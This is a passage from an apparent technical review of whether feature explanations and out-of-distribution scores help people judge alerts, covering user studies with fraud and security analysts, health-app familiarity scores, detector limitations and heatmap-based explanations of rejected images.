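Stanzione and colleagues also gave the data to five large language models, as charts, summary statistics or written descriptions, and asked them to name one affected measurement. The models answered correctly in only 1% to 2% of cases on average, and telling them in advance whether a fault was present raised this by about 7 percentage points. Each model had a single attempt and no special training for the system. None of these 2026 studies tested sequential feature explanations, LookOut, x-PACS or PARs, so it remains unknown which of the four would best help an analyst find a known cause.

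## Alert review: whether feature explanations improve decisions

An explanation can name the right features and still not help anyone decide whether an alert is real. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether explanations help with this decision. The 159 participants, mostly students, were split into three groups. The alerts came from a classifier, not an outlier detector. An alert was any case the classifier had assigned to the class of interest, much as a bank's model flags payments as fraud, and participants had to say whether the classifier was right.

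The researchers expected SHAP explanations to make people more accurate and, for cases with many features, to reduce the time and mental effort they needed. They expected these effects to depend on how reasonable the explanation seemed. Every participant saw the feature values, the model's confidence score for the case and its average score, so the experiments measured what SHAP adds to a confidence score.

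### Two experiments with students

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged a model that used five census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten alerts twice, first without SHAP and then with it. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it (χ² = 0.89, p = 0.346). An equivalence test ruled out a change of 5 percentage points or more. The test statistics imply a gain of about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 3.5. The design may hide some of the benefit because people had already committed to an answer before they saw the explanation.

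In another round, the students rated their mental effort from 1 to 9 on five alerts without SHAP and five others with it. The average was 4.7 without SHAP and 4.8 with it. But the researchers left out two of the five SHAP alerts because they took significantly less effort than the others. Those two may just have been easy cases, but if SHAP made them easy, leaving them out removed the benefit the test was meant to measure.

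The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and a model that used 13 features to predict whether secondary-school pupils would pass mathematics. This time nobody judged the same alert twice. Beforehand, 20 other students had said how they thought each feature value should count toward the prediction, and their answers were used to measure how well each explanation matched intuition. SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy or effort, whether or not the explanation was intuitive. The response times did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so the experiment can't show whether SHAP affected speed. The experiment was also far less precise than the first. For someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP, the confidence interval for accuracy with SHAP runs from 42% to 80%.

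After the first experiment, the students wrote 22 group reports on how they had decided. They mentioned the feature values most often, followed by the model's confidence score. They used SHAP mainly to adjust that score. One group thought a score was too low because SHAP showed that a capital gain had lowered it, which made no sense to them. Weerts and colleagues find the reliance on confidence scores worrying, since a model with 80% confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time.

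The explanations changed what people thought about, but this extra attention did not measurably improve their answers. In five of the 14 alerts in the second experiment, participants who saw SHAP mentioned a particular feature much more often than those who did not. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people with SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 without it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to outlier detectors. A classifier's SHAP chart at least concerns the question the reviewer has to answer. A chart for an outlier score may help even less, because it doesn't show whether the case is harmful. But an analyst with hundreds of features may need to be told where to look, whereas the students could easily read all five or 13 values themselves.

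### Fraud analysts reviewing purchases

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a similar test with professionals. An online retailer's model scores each purchase for fraud, and people review only those with middling scores, about 15% of which are fraudulent. Three fraud analysts, the only ones available for this work, approved, declined or escalated 500 such purchases under each of seven conditions. The explanations listed the six most influential features according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. One control condition showed randomly chosen features, and another showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

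Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would earn. Approving a fraudulent purchase counts as a loss of three times its price, and declining a legitimate one counts as a loss of 0.8 times its price.

| Shown to analysts | Regret (%) | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy (%) |
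|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Data and model score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

The score made analysts faster, mostly because they escalated fewer purchases, and each escalation counts as ten extra minutes. Adding explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy, and analysts were significantly slower with SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) than with the score alone. They still felt surer with explanations, reporting that they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the highest regret in the table. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor information, but decided about as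 well with them as with the real ones.

Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large change in how many the analysts caught. The conditions came in a fixed order, with the explanations last. Practice should have made the analysts faster by that point, so the slowdown is more convincing.

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), whose results were more favourable to explanations. The model's score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases in that sample were fraudulent, analysts could not escalate, and the accuracy measure weighted all purchases and all kinds of error equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the high fraud rate hurt the analysts' performance because they expected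 little fraud.

### More favourable results since 2025

Three recent experiments found that help with alerts improves decisions, although none of them compares feature attributions with no explanation.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) comes closest to contradicting the null result. In its experiment, 12 security analysts and 12 students each judged 16 alerts, with the AI's recommendation presented in four ways. Accuracy was 65% with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a counterfactual explanation, and 82% with a confidence bar that people could expand to read the reason. An example of a counterfactual is that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. People took longest with counterfactuals (21 seconds, compared with 18 for confidence only)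 and found them the most tiring.

Since the students in the SHAP experiments also started with a confidence score, this result suggests that reasons in words or counterfactuals may help where SHAP charts don't. But the statistics need to be checked with a replication. Each person judged only four alerts per format, so luck should have made individual scores vary widely. If the answers were independent, accuracies like these would give an F statistic of about 3, which is borderline significant, but the paper reports 18.42.

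*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which features of a network alert to show. Thirteen people, nearly all without experience of intrusion detection, classified 65.4% of alerts correctly when they saw every feature and 86.5% when they saw only the selected ones. The time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. SHAP explanations were available in both conditions, so the gain came from showing fewer features. The gain was 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on one kind of alert, in which harmless traffic resembled an attack. Accuracy was also 65.4% when people could switch between the selected features and the full set, but this condition always came last and they may have been tired.

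*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest experiment, a Microsoft study of its own product. The study randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, who judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. The second group's emails were sorted to put those the AI considered malicious first, but the analysts didn't know this. The third group had the sorted emails and also saw the AI's verdicts and written reasons. Bono estimates that the full system lets analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they review only the emails the AI calls malicious. Depending on the scenario, 13% to 22% of the productivity gain came from seeing the verdicts and reasons. The trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts, so the reasons may have contributed little.

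The verdicts and reasons also made some errors harder to catch. The AI had judged all the sampled emails correctly, so Bono created artificial mistakes, for example by giving a plausible reason why a malicious email was harmless. Analysts who saw the AI's output missed 46% of these malicious emails, compared with 17% for analysts without it. They also correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65%. In a typical queue, with 19 harmless emails that the AI clears correctly and one attack that it wrongly clears, analysts with AI would raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.3 more attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack does.

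### Right verdicts without the right reason

All of these experiments score the analyst's verdict, but a correct verdict may not show that the analyst understood the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) also asked analysts for their reasons. Twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches company networks for attacks, had 30 minutes to review six real alarms from their own systems. Using their normal tools and no AI help, they decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

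| Alarm | Real or false | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave 60 correct verdicts out of 72 (83%). They wrote a reason for 57 of these, and by the paper's count 22 of the reasons (39%) identified the actual cause, although the reasons in the table add up to 23. A footnote describes the Windows alarm as real, but the scoring treats it as false, so the right answer may have been less clear than the table suggests.

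Three reviewers graded the reasons. They generally accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood why the alarm was real or false, or if it would be useful to a colleague. They rejected "This is suspicious" and any reason given for a wrong verdict. For the developers' traffic, they accepted "developer test" but rejected "download Ubuntu", which described what had happened but not the firewall rule that permitted it. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the grades before discussing the rest. One reviewer had at first rejected "developer test" as too vague, which shows how much a grade can depend on knowing the SOC.

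Guessing between the two possible verdicts would get about half of them right, and someone who called every alarm false would have got four of the six right without reading any. Experienced analysts can also reach a correct verdict without stating a reason. Some confirmed that they had cleared the developers' traffic because it felt normal, an approach that would miss an attack that also looked normal. Still, the 39% probably understates what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes per alarm, no reward for careful writing, and perhaps little practice at explaining their reasoning in writing.

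Moosmann and colleagues also searched for earlier research on the question. Of the 257 documents they found, 74 were distinct peer-reviewed papers, and 54 of those included a user study. They added one more paper found through references, for a total of 55. Only one of these tested whether working analysts could justify their verdicts, and its four analysts chose from prepared answers.

The field study did not test outlier explanations, but it shows what information they would need to include. An attribution for the first alarm might correctly show that one machine had contacted an unusual number of ports. The analyst would also need to know that the machine was the company's own security scanner, which was recorded in a separate equipment database. Many participants complained of missing information. Nearly all of it was in the logs or that database, but they had trouble finding it in time.

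### What analysts ask for

The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted explanations they could check against the rest of the purchase data and their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate past explanations had been. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. In another study, security operations center analysts interviewed about SHAP and LIME explanations of alerts found it useful when important features were highlighted. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that explanations are more useful inside analysts' existing tools than in separate displays, and that many explanations don't correspond to the concepts security staff work with.

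Fraud analysts often want to turn a new pattern into a rule that catches similar cases in future. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) describes ALARM, a system that uses outlier explanations to help them do this. ALARM detects outliers, calculates which features made each one unusual, and groups those with similar explanations. It then offers plots of each group and candidate rules from x-PACS. Analysts can edit the rules while seeing how many outliers and ordinary cases each rule would catch.

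Three fraud analysts at the bank Capital One tried ALARM. On simulated data, they wrote rules of similar quality with ALARM and with their usual tools, and the paper reports an average of about 6 minutes with ALARM and 8 without. This time saving is doubtful because the analysts always used ALARM second, on outliers they had already studied. For the first rule each analyst wrote, the times were also closer, at 6 minutes 35 seconds with ALARM and 6 minutes 55 seconds without. On real card transactions, all three adjusted an existing fraud rule so that it flagged slightly fewer legitimate purchases, and only one of the adjusted rules caught less fraud.

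The analysts most valued being able to change a rule and see the effect immediately. They relied on simple histograms and density plots, and found the LookOut scatter plots and the map of outlier groups too complex. One liked the automatic rules best, while others preferred to write their own. The analysts also asked for ways to split and merge groups, write rules with "or", and include other records, such as a vendor's transactions from the previous month.

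## Health apps: a score for how familiar the input is

Users of a health app produce the input themselves, for example by photographing a mole or recording their breathing, and may do so in poor light, with an unusual phone or with the camera pointing at the wrong thing. Park, Awadalla and colleagues added outlier detectors to three health models and tested whether laypeople could use the result (*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, 2021). The laypeople saw a score from 0 to 100 for how familiar the input was, but no further explanation.

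### Faces diagnosed as vascular lesions

The skin model sorts close-up images of skin into seven kinds of lesion, including melanoma. The lung model classifies recordings as normal, wheezing, crackling, or both wheezing and crackling. The Parkinson's model uses motion-sensor readings from a person at rest to judge whether they have the disease. On data from the same collections as their training data, the models' accuracy was 92.05%, 78.50% and 82.01%, respectively.

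The researchers then gave the models inputs unrelated to their tasks. The skin model classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion (an abnormality of the blood vessels) and pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks as various skin lesions. The lung model classified speech, footsteps and laughter as crackles or wheezes. The Parkinson's model diagnosed the disease in many healthy people who were walking or exercising.

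The models also did worse on data that did suit their task. On ISIC 2017, an earlier collection of skin-lesion images, the skin model's accuracy fell to 74.00%. On recordings from a different electronic stethoscope, the lung model was right 2.10% of the time, although random guessing among four classes would give 25%. It must have been systematically wrong, perhaps because of how the device processes sound or how the researchers matched the labels. The Parkinson's model scored 26.67% on healthy people imitating patients, though the correct output for a good imitation is debatable.

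### Three detectors for neural networks

Park and colleagues chose detectors that work on a trained neural network without retraining it. A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. Early layers respond mostly to simple things such as edges and colours. The last layer gives one number per class, called a logit, and the network converts the logits into probabilities.

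The Mahalanobis detector records, for each layer, the average features μ_c of every class c and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new input x with features f(x), it calculates

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the squared distance from the height and shoe-size example, with many more features. Because of the minus sign, a higher value means a more familiar input, and the maximum picks the nearest class. A face gets a low value in a layer where its features are far from those of all seven lesion classes. The detector then combines the values from the layers.

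The Gram detector checks which features occur together. For layer l, it arranges the features in a table F_l, with a row for each feature and a column for each position in the picture, and calculates

G_l^p = (F_l^p F_l^pᵀ)^(1/p).

The power p applies to each entry, and higher powers emphasise strong responses. With p = 1, the detector computes an entry by multiplying two features position by position and adding the products. Suppose one feature responds to redness and another to sharp borders, with values of (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2) at three positions. Their entry is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. If the border values were (0, 3, 0), the entry would be 0, because redness and sharp borders never occur at the same position. The detector stores the lowest and highest value of every entry for each class in the training data. It then adds up how far a new input's entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted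 class.

The energy detector uses only the logits f_i(x) of the K classes:

E(x) = −T log Σ_i e^(f_i(x)/T), with i running from 1 to K.

The researchers left the setting T at 1. Higher energy means a more unusual input. Logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability of 98.7%, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. But their energies are −10.01 and −5.01, so the second input counts as more unusual. The energy score helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce lower logits.

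### Far and near shifts

The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution inputs that each detector flagged when the threshold let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Flagging at random would catch 5%.

| Model and input | Model's accuracy | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: faces | – | 100.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Skin: animals and vehicles | – | 99.8 | 95.1 | 5.1 |
| Skin: ISIC 2017 | 74.0 | 10.1 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
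| Lung: sounds from YouTube | – | 98.0 | 96.6 | 8.1 |
| Lung: other stethoscope | 2.1 | 45.6 | 41.8 | 7.3 |
| Parkinson's: everyday activities | 45.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Parkinson's: exercise and other activities | 10.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Parkinson's: imitated symptoms | 26.7 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The Mahalanobis and Gram detectors caught nearly everything that was clearly unrelated to the task. The energy method caught none of the faces, although its AUROC for them was 0.80. Most faces had a higher energy than a typical lesion, but none crossed the threshold, which only the most unusual 5% of lesions exceeded. Park and colleagues point out that the energy method works much better when the network is retrained for it, but they had ruled out retraining.

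Near shifts matter more to users because people can't see them. Users can notice without a detector that they photographed their face by mistake, but they have no way of knowing that a mole diagnosis is less reliable because their camera is unlike those in the training data. Of 1,000 ISIC pictures, the skin model gets 260 wrong, and the Mahalanobis detector flags 101 of the 1,000. Even if the model got all 101 wrong, the other 159 errors would get no warning.

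Many ISIC pictures probably look just like the training pictures, which would explain why the detectors miss them. Catching every one would not solve the problem, because 74% of the rejected diagnoses would be correct. The earlier simulations with a perfect outlier detector had the same drawback.

### From an outlier score to a confidence score

Raw outlier scores are hard for a layperson to interpret, so the researchers converted them to a familiarity score from 0 to 100. They used a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs fall within. Any input within the threshold gets a familiarity score of 90 to 100. Beyond it, the familiarity score falls from 90 to 0 over an interval as wide as the range of outlier scores within the threshold. For example, if the outlier scores of familiar inputs start at 20 and the threshold is 60, an input with an outlier score of 40 gets 95, one at 80 gets 45, and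 any at 100 or above gets 0.

A score of 92 means that the input resembles the training data, but the researchers called it a confidence score, so many people would read it as a 92% chance that the diagnosis is right. With the Mahalanobis detector, about 90% of the ISIC pictures would score 90 or more, and at least 18% of the diagnoses for those pictures would be wrong.

### What 192 people made of the score

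The participants were laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid $3 for a 15-minute survey. The reported 155 men and 67 women add up to 222, not the stated total of 192. Each participant judged 24 simulated results, which covered every combination of data type (images, sounds or motion data), familiar or unfamiliar input, positive or negative diagnosis, and confidence score shown or hidden. The survey described every model as 90% accurate. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

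The score had a significant effect on both answers in every comparison. The table gives the effect size r, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| | Trust | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Familiar inputs (high score) | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar inputs (low score) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Positive diagnoses | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Negative diagnoses | 0.39 | 0.10 |
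| Images | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Sounds | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Motion data | 0.36 | 0.13 |

People's stated trust changed more than their willingness to act. Their willingness to act changed least for negative diagnoses, which is worrying because a false all-clear from an unsuitable photograph could lead someone to put off seeing a doctor.

Park and colleagues report that high scores raised trust and low scores reduced it, as one would want. But they give no average ratings, and the effect sizes cast some doubt on this pattern. If trust had risen for familiar inputs and fallen by a similar amount for unfamiliar ones, the two changes would largely cancel out in the combined analysis, leaving an effect of about 0.08. The reported effect is 0.39, close to the average of the two separate effects, 0.48 and 0.32. Perhaps the researchers counted any change in the expected direction as positive. If not, people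 trusted results more whenever they saw a score, even a low one. That could do harm, since the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found problems such as over-reliance in 10 of 57 studies, with some clinicians accepting incorrect advice.

After each type of data, participants saw five new inputs without scores and picked the ones they thought would score high. The researchers measured success with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct picks by the number of inputs that were either picked or correct. It averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion data. The researchers call this a learning effect, but they did not test people beforehand. Many participants could probably have guessed that a skin model needs pictures of skin. The index can also be fairly high when people don't discriminate between inputs. If three of the five inputs were suitable,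 someone who picked all five would score 0.6.

The decisions were hypothetical, and participants knew the data were not their own. The scores also always matched the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that randomising the scores would have helped separate the effect of the number from people's own impression of the input. It would also have shown what happens when the detector is wrong, for instance when it gives a bad photograph a 96. The ISIC results show that such errors are normal for a near shift.

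Users can't tell from the score alone what to do next. A score of 30 might mean that the picture is blurred, in which case a second photograph would help. It might also mean that the model learned only from pale skin and the user's skin is dark. Park and colleagues mention this second case as useful information for developers, but the user would need it too, because taking more photographs wouldn't help.

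### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

According to Li and colleagues, refining such detectors won't remove the misses, because they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based detectors such as Mahalanobis measure how unusual the network's features are, and logit-based ones such as energy measure roughly how undecided the network is between the classes it knows. An input from a different source can still have typical features and be classified confidently.

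Networks aren't trained to learn features that don't help separate their own classes. The researchers trained one to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

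To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, the researchers trained an "oracle" on the features of both ordinary pictures and outliers, with the correct labels, an advantage no real detector has. With four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even the oracle could not fully separate the more difficult outliers from the ordinary pictures. This result only estimates the limit, because the oracle was restricted to a straight boundary between the two groups.

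Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When the researchers used the outliers to select the most informative directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on other sets, and a developer doesn't know in advance which outliers will appear.

Detectors based on logits can flag ordinary inputs and miss unusual ones. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the network doesn't score any one class clearly above the rest. Logit-based detectors separated these pictures from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network's confidence was as high for pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes, as for familiar pictures, and detection was no better than chance. The faces that the energy score missed seem to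 be a similar case.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found related confusion in networks trained on partly mislabelled data. Low-confidence errors made up 93% of the networks' mistakes on familiar inputs, and detectors tended to confuse these errors with outliers. Flagging such an input is useful because the prediction is wrong, but the explanation "This input is unlike the training data" would be false.

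Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Combining features with logits did not help consistently. Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved detection on most test sets but lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for outliers similar to the samples. For example, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice. Very large networks did better, but even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, had an oracle error of more than 5%.

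Another remedy is to model the training data directly and flag whatever is improbable. The researchers use a one-dimensional example to show why this can fail. Ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values treats −1 as more unusual than 0.5, although 0.5 is more likely to be an outlier. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both curves, ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92. How likely an input is to be an outlier depends on what the outliers look like as well as on how probable the input is among ordinary data.

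The critique is convincing about what the detectors measure, but it matters more for some uses than others. The detectors caught the faces and the YouTube sounds from their odd features alone. Knowing that the ISIC pictures came from elsewhere would not tell the user whether the diagnosis was right. The "anything else" class is unrealistic for a self-driving car, which could meet almost anything, but it may suit an app whose users make predictable mistakes. The critique matters most for diseases that the model never learned. If a rare lesion differs from a mole only in features that the network had no reason to learn, the app will call it a mole with a high confidence score.

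No direct published reply to the critique seems to exist. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) partly address how to choose a detector without knowing the outliers. They compared 22 scores and found that the best choice depended on the type of network and the size of the shift. How tightly a network clusters its classes helped predict which scores would do well. They learned this relation from one network design and used it to shortlist about eight scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best fixed score did. However, someone would still have to choose from the shortlist, and for networks trained on ImageNet, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

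### Where detection stands in 2026

Screening out plainly irrelevant pictures now looks fairly easy. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that telling photographs of the retina from other pictures may not require a neural network. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a tool for doctors that checks each picture before classifying it. In a test with 50 brain scans and 50 unrelated pictures, the check's only mistake was rejecting one brain scan. The test did not include damaged scans or brain images from other types of scanner, both of which would have been harder.

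Three comparisons on medical images show how much harder near shifts are. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a detector that models the probability of a network's features. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used images of skin and tissue to test whether detectors recognise diseases that a classifier never learned. The last column gives the share of outliers that passed when the threshold let through 95% of familiar inputs.

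| Comparison | Detector | Outliers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging*, far | Probability model | 0.0 |
| *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging*, near | Probability model | 29.1 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, near | Mahalanobis, all layers | 12.0 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, near | Mahalanobis, one late layer | 51.3 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, near | Energy | 92.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, unseen diseases | Best automatic method | 72.6 |
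| Ye and colleagues, unseen diseases | Same, with doctors' feedback | 60.3 |

The 12.0% is less impressive than it looks. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the all-layer Mahalanobis detector mainly picks up changes of scanner or staining, which affect the simple features in early layers. It separated tumour cells of another species almost perfectly when the scanner and laboratory had also changed, but did much worse on a different type of human tumour from the same scanner and laboratory. The detector also uses sample outliers to weight the layers, and an app developer may not have any.

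Logit-based detectors did badly because networks can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When a network trained on surgical instruments predicted "grasper", the average probability it assigned was 79% on familiar video and 94% on video of robotic instruments it had not been trained on. Detectors' rankings on everyday photographs did not predict how well they worked on medical images.

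Far shifts can be hard to detect too. On the same instrument classifier, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.76 for near shifts, such as other instruments, but only 0.51 for pictures of bowel polyps and eye surgery. "Near" and "far" describe how different the pictures look to people, and the network's features may not reflect that difference.

Ye and colleagues tried to reduce misses by sending up to 5% of cases, those with borderline scores, to a doctor. Their system stores the features of the cases the doctor has judged and raises or lowers the scores of later cases that resemble them. This cut the share of missed outliers from 51% to 22% on one set of tissue images, but the share was still 68% and 74% on the two sets of skin images. The tests used the datasets' labels in place of doctors' answers. Real doctors sometimes disagree or make mistakes, so they would probably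 help less.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions without pen marks, then tested 40 detectors on pictures with ink on the skin. Most detectors caught red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, better than black, green or purple ink. For the Mahalanobis detector, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Yet black ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

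To check that colour was the cause, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of the pictures, and the effect persisted. They attribute it to the Mahalanobis formula, which gives less weight to differences along directions in which the training data vary a lot. Large colour changes tend to lie along such directions, so they add little to the distance. The researchers used the colour charts to identify the colour-sensitive directions, and removing these narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink. Knowledge of one kind of outlier therefore helped with another, which is slightly more hopeful than the results of Li and colleagues, although charts and ink on pictures of skin are fairly similar problems.

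### "Indeterminate" patients in a hospital

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model that flags unfamiliar patients and has reached hospitals. It repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Before each estimate, it compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data fit neither group, it labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

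The researchers evaluated COMPOSER on data from 515,720 patients. It flagged 8% of the time windows with sepsis as indeterminate, and about 20% of those without. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. The indeterminate flag probably contributed, but COMPOSER also processes missing data differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the flag's effect.

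Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much information is missing, so that the system could recommend an action such as ordering more laboratory tests. The flag would then include a simple outlier explanation. For example, a nurse could learn that a patient is indeterminate because most of the blood results are missing, and would know that more tests are needed.

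Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego, where its alerts went to nurses. In the five months after its introduction, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, a relative reduction of 17% from the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model predicted without it. The study compared periods before and after the introduction instead of assigning patients at random, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. It also evaluated the system as a whole, so it can't show whether labelling patients indeterminate helped. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that keeps the check for unfamiliar inputs and, when COMPOSER's risk score is uncertain, uses a language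 model to consider other possible diagnoses.

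## Image classifiers: explaining a rejected picture by regions, concepts and changes

A flag on a hospital record can come with a reason, such as missing blood results, because the record consists of named values. A photograph consists of unnamed pixel values, none of which is odd in a way that a person would recognise. Even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a size that many experiments use, has 3,072 of these values. Attributing the flag to individual pixels may not help. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that feature attributions can look much the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

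Suppose an animal-photo classifier labels a picture of a sheepskin rug "collie", and its outlier detector rejects the picture. Researchers have built one method that colours the regions that differ from a photograph of a collie, another that lists the typical collie traits that are missing, and a third that shows how little would have to change for the classifier to choose another animal.

### Regions that differ from a familiar picture

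*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hornauer and Belagiannis, 2023) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, a decoder, to draw a heatmap. The heatmap is the same size as the photograph, and strong colours mark unusual regions. The decoder receives the predicted class and the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, but not the photograph itself.

For an inlier, the decoder should produce a blank heatmap, with zero at every pixel. For an outlier there is no obvious right answer, because nobody has marked which parts of a rug are unlike a collie. The researchers therefore construct one. Among the training pictures of the predicted class, they find the one whose features are closest to the outlier's, and subtract:

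h = norm(closest training picture) − norm(outlier),

where norm scales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. If a pixel has the value 0.6 in the collie picture and −0.2 in the rug picture, the target for that pixel is 0.8. The decoder learns by reducing the squared difference between its heatmap and the target. For outliers, each pixel's error counts 1 + 5|h| times, so a pixel with a target of 0.8 counts five times as much as one with a target of 0. Without this weighting, the many blank regions would dominate the training.

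The method computes the outlier score directly from the heatmap. It takes the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel, then averages these values over the picture. A heatmap with a value of 0.8 in one quarter of the picture and 0 elsewhere scores 0.2, and so does one with 0.2 everywhere. A user can tell these two cases apart by looking at the heatmap, but not from the score alone.

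But the target compares colours at fixed positions, not objects. If the closest collie stood on grass, the living-room floor around the rug will be coloured, although the floor isn't strange. Any part of the rug that happens to match the collie picture in colour will stay blank. A user who reads the coloured regions as "the strange parts" will often be wrong. Much of the decoder's layout is also guesswork, because the second-to-last layer in networks of this design normally averages over all positions in the picture. In the paper's examples of landscapes and textures, the colour spreads over the whole image, so a user learns little more from it than from the flag.

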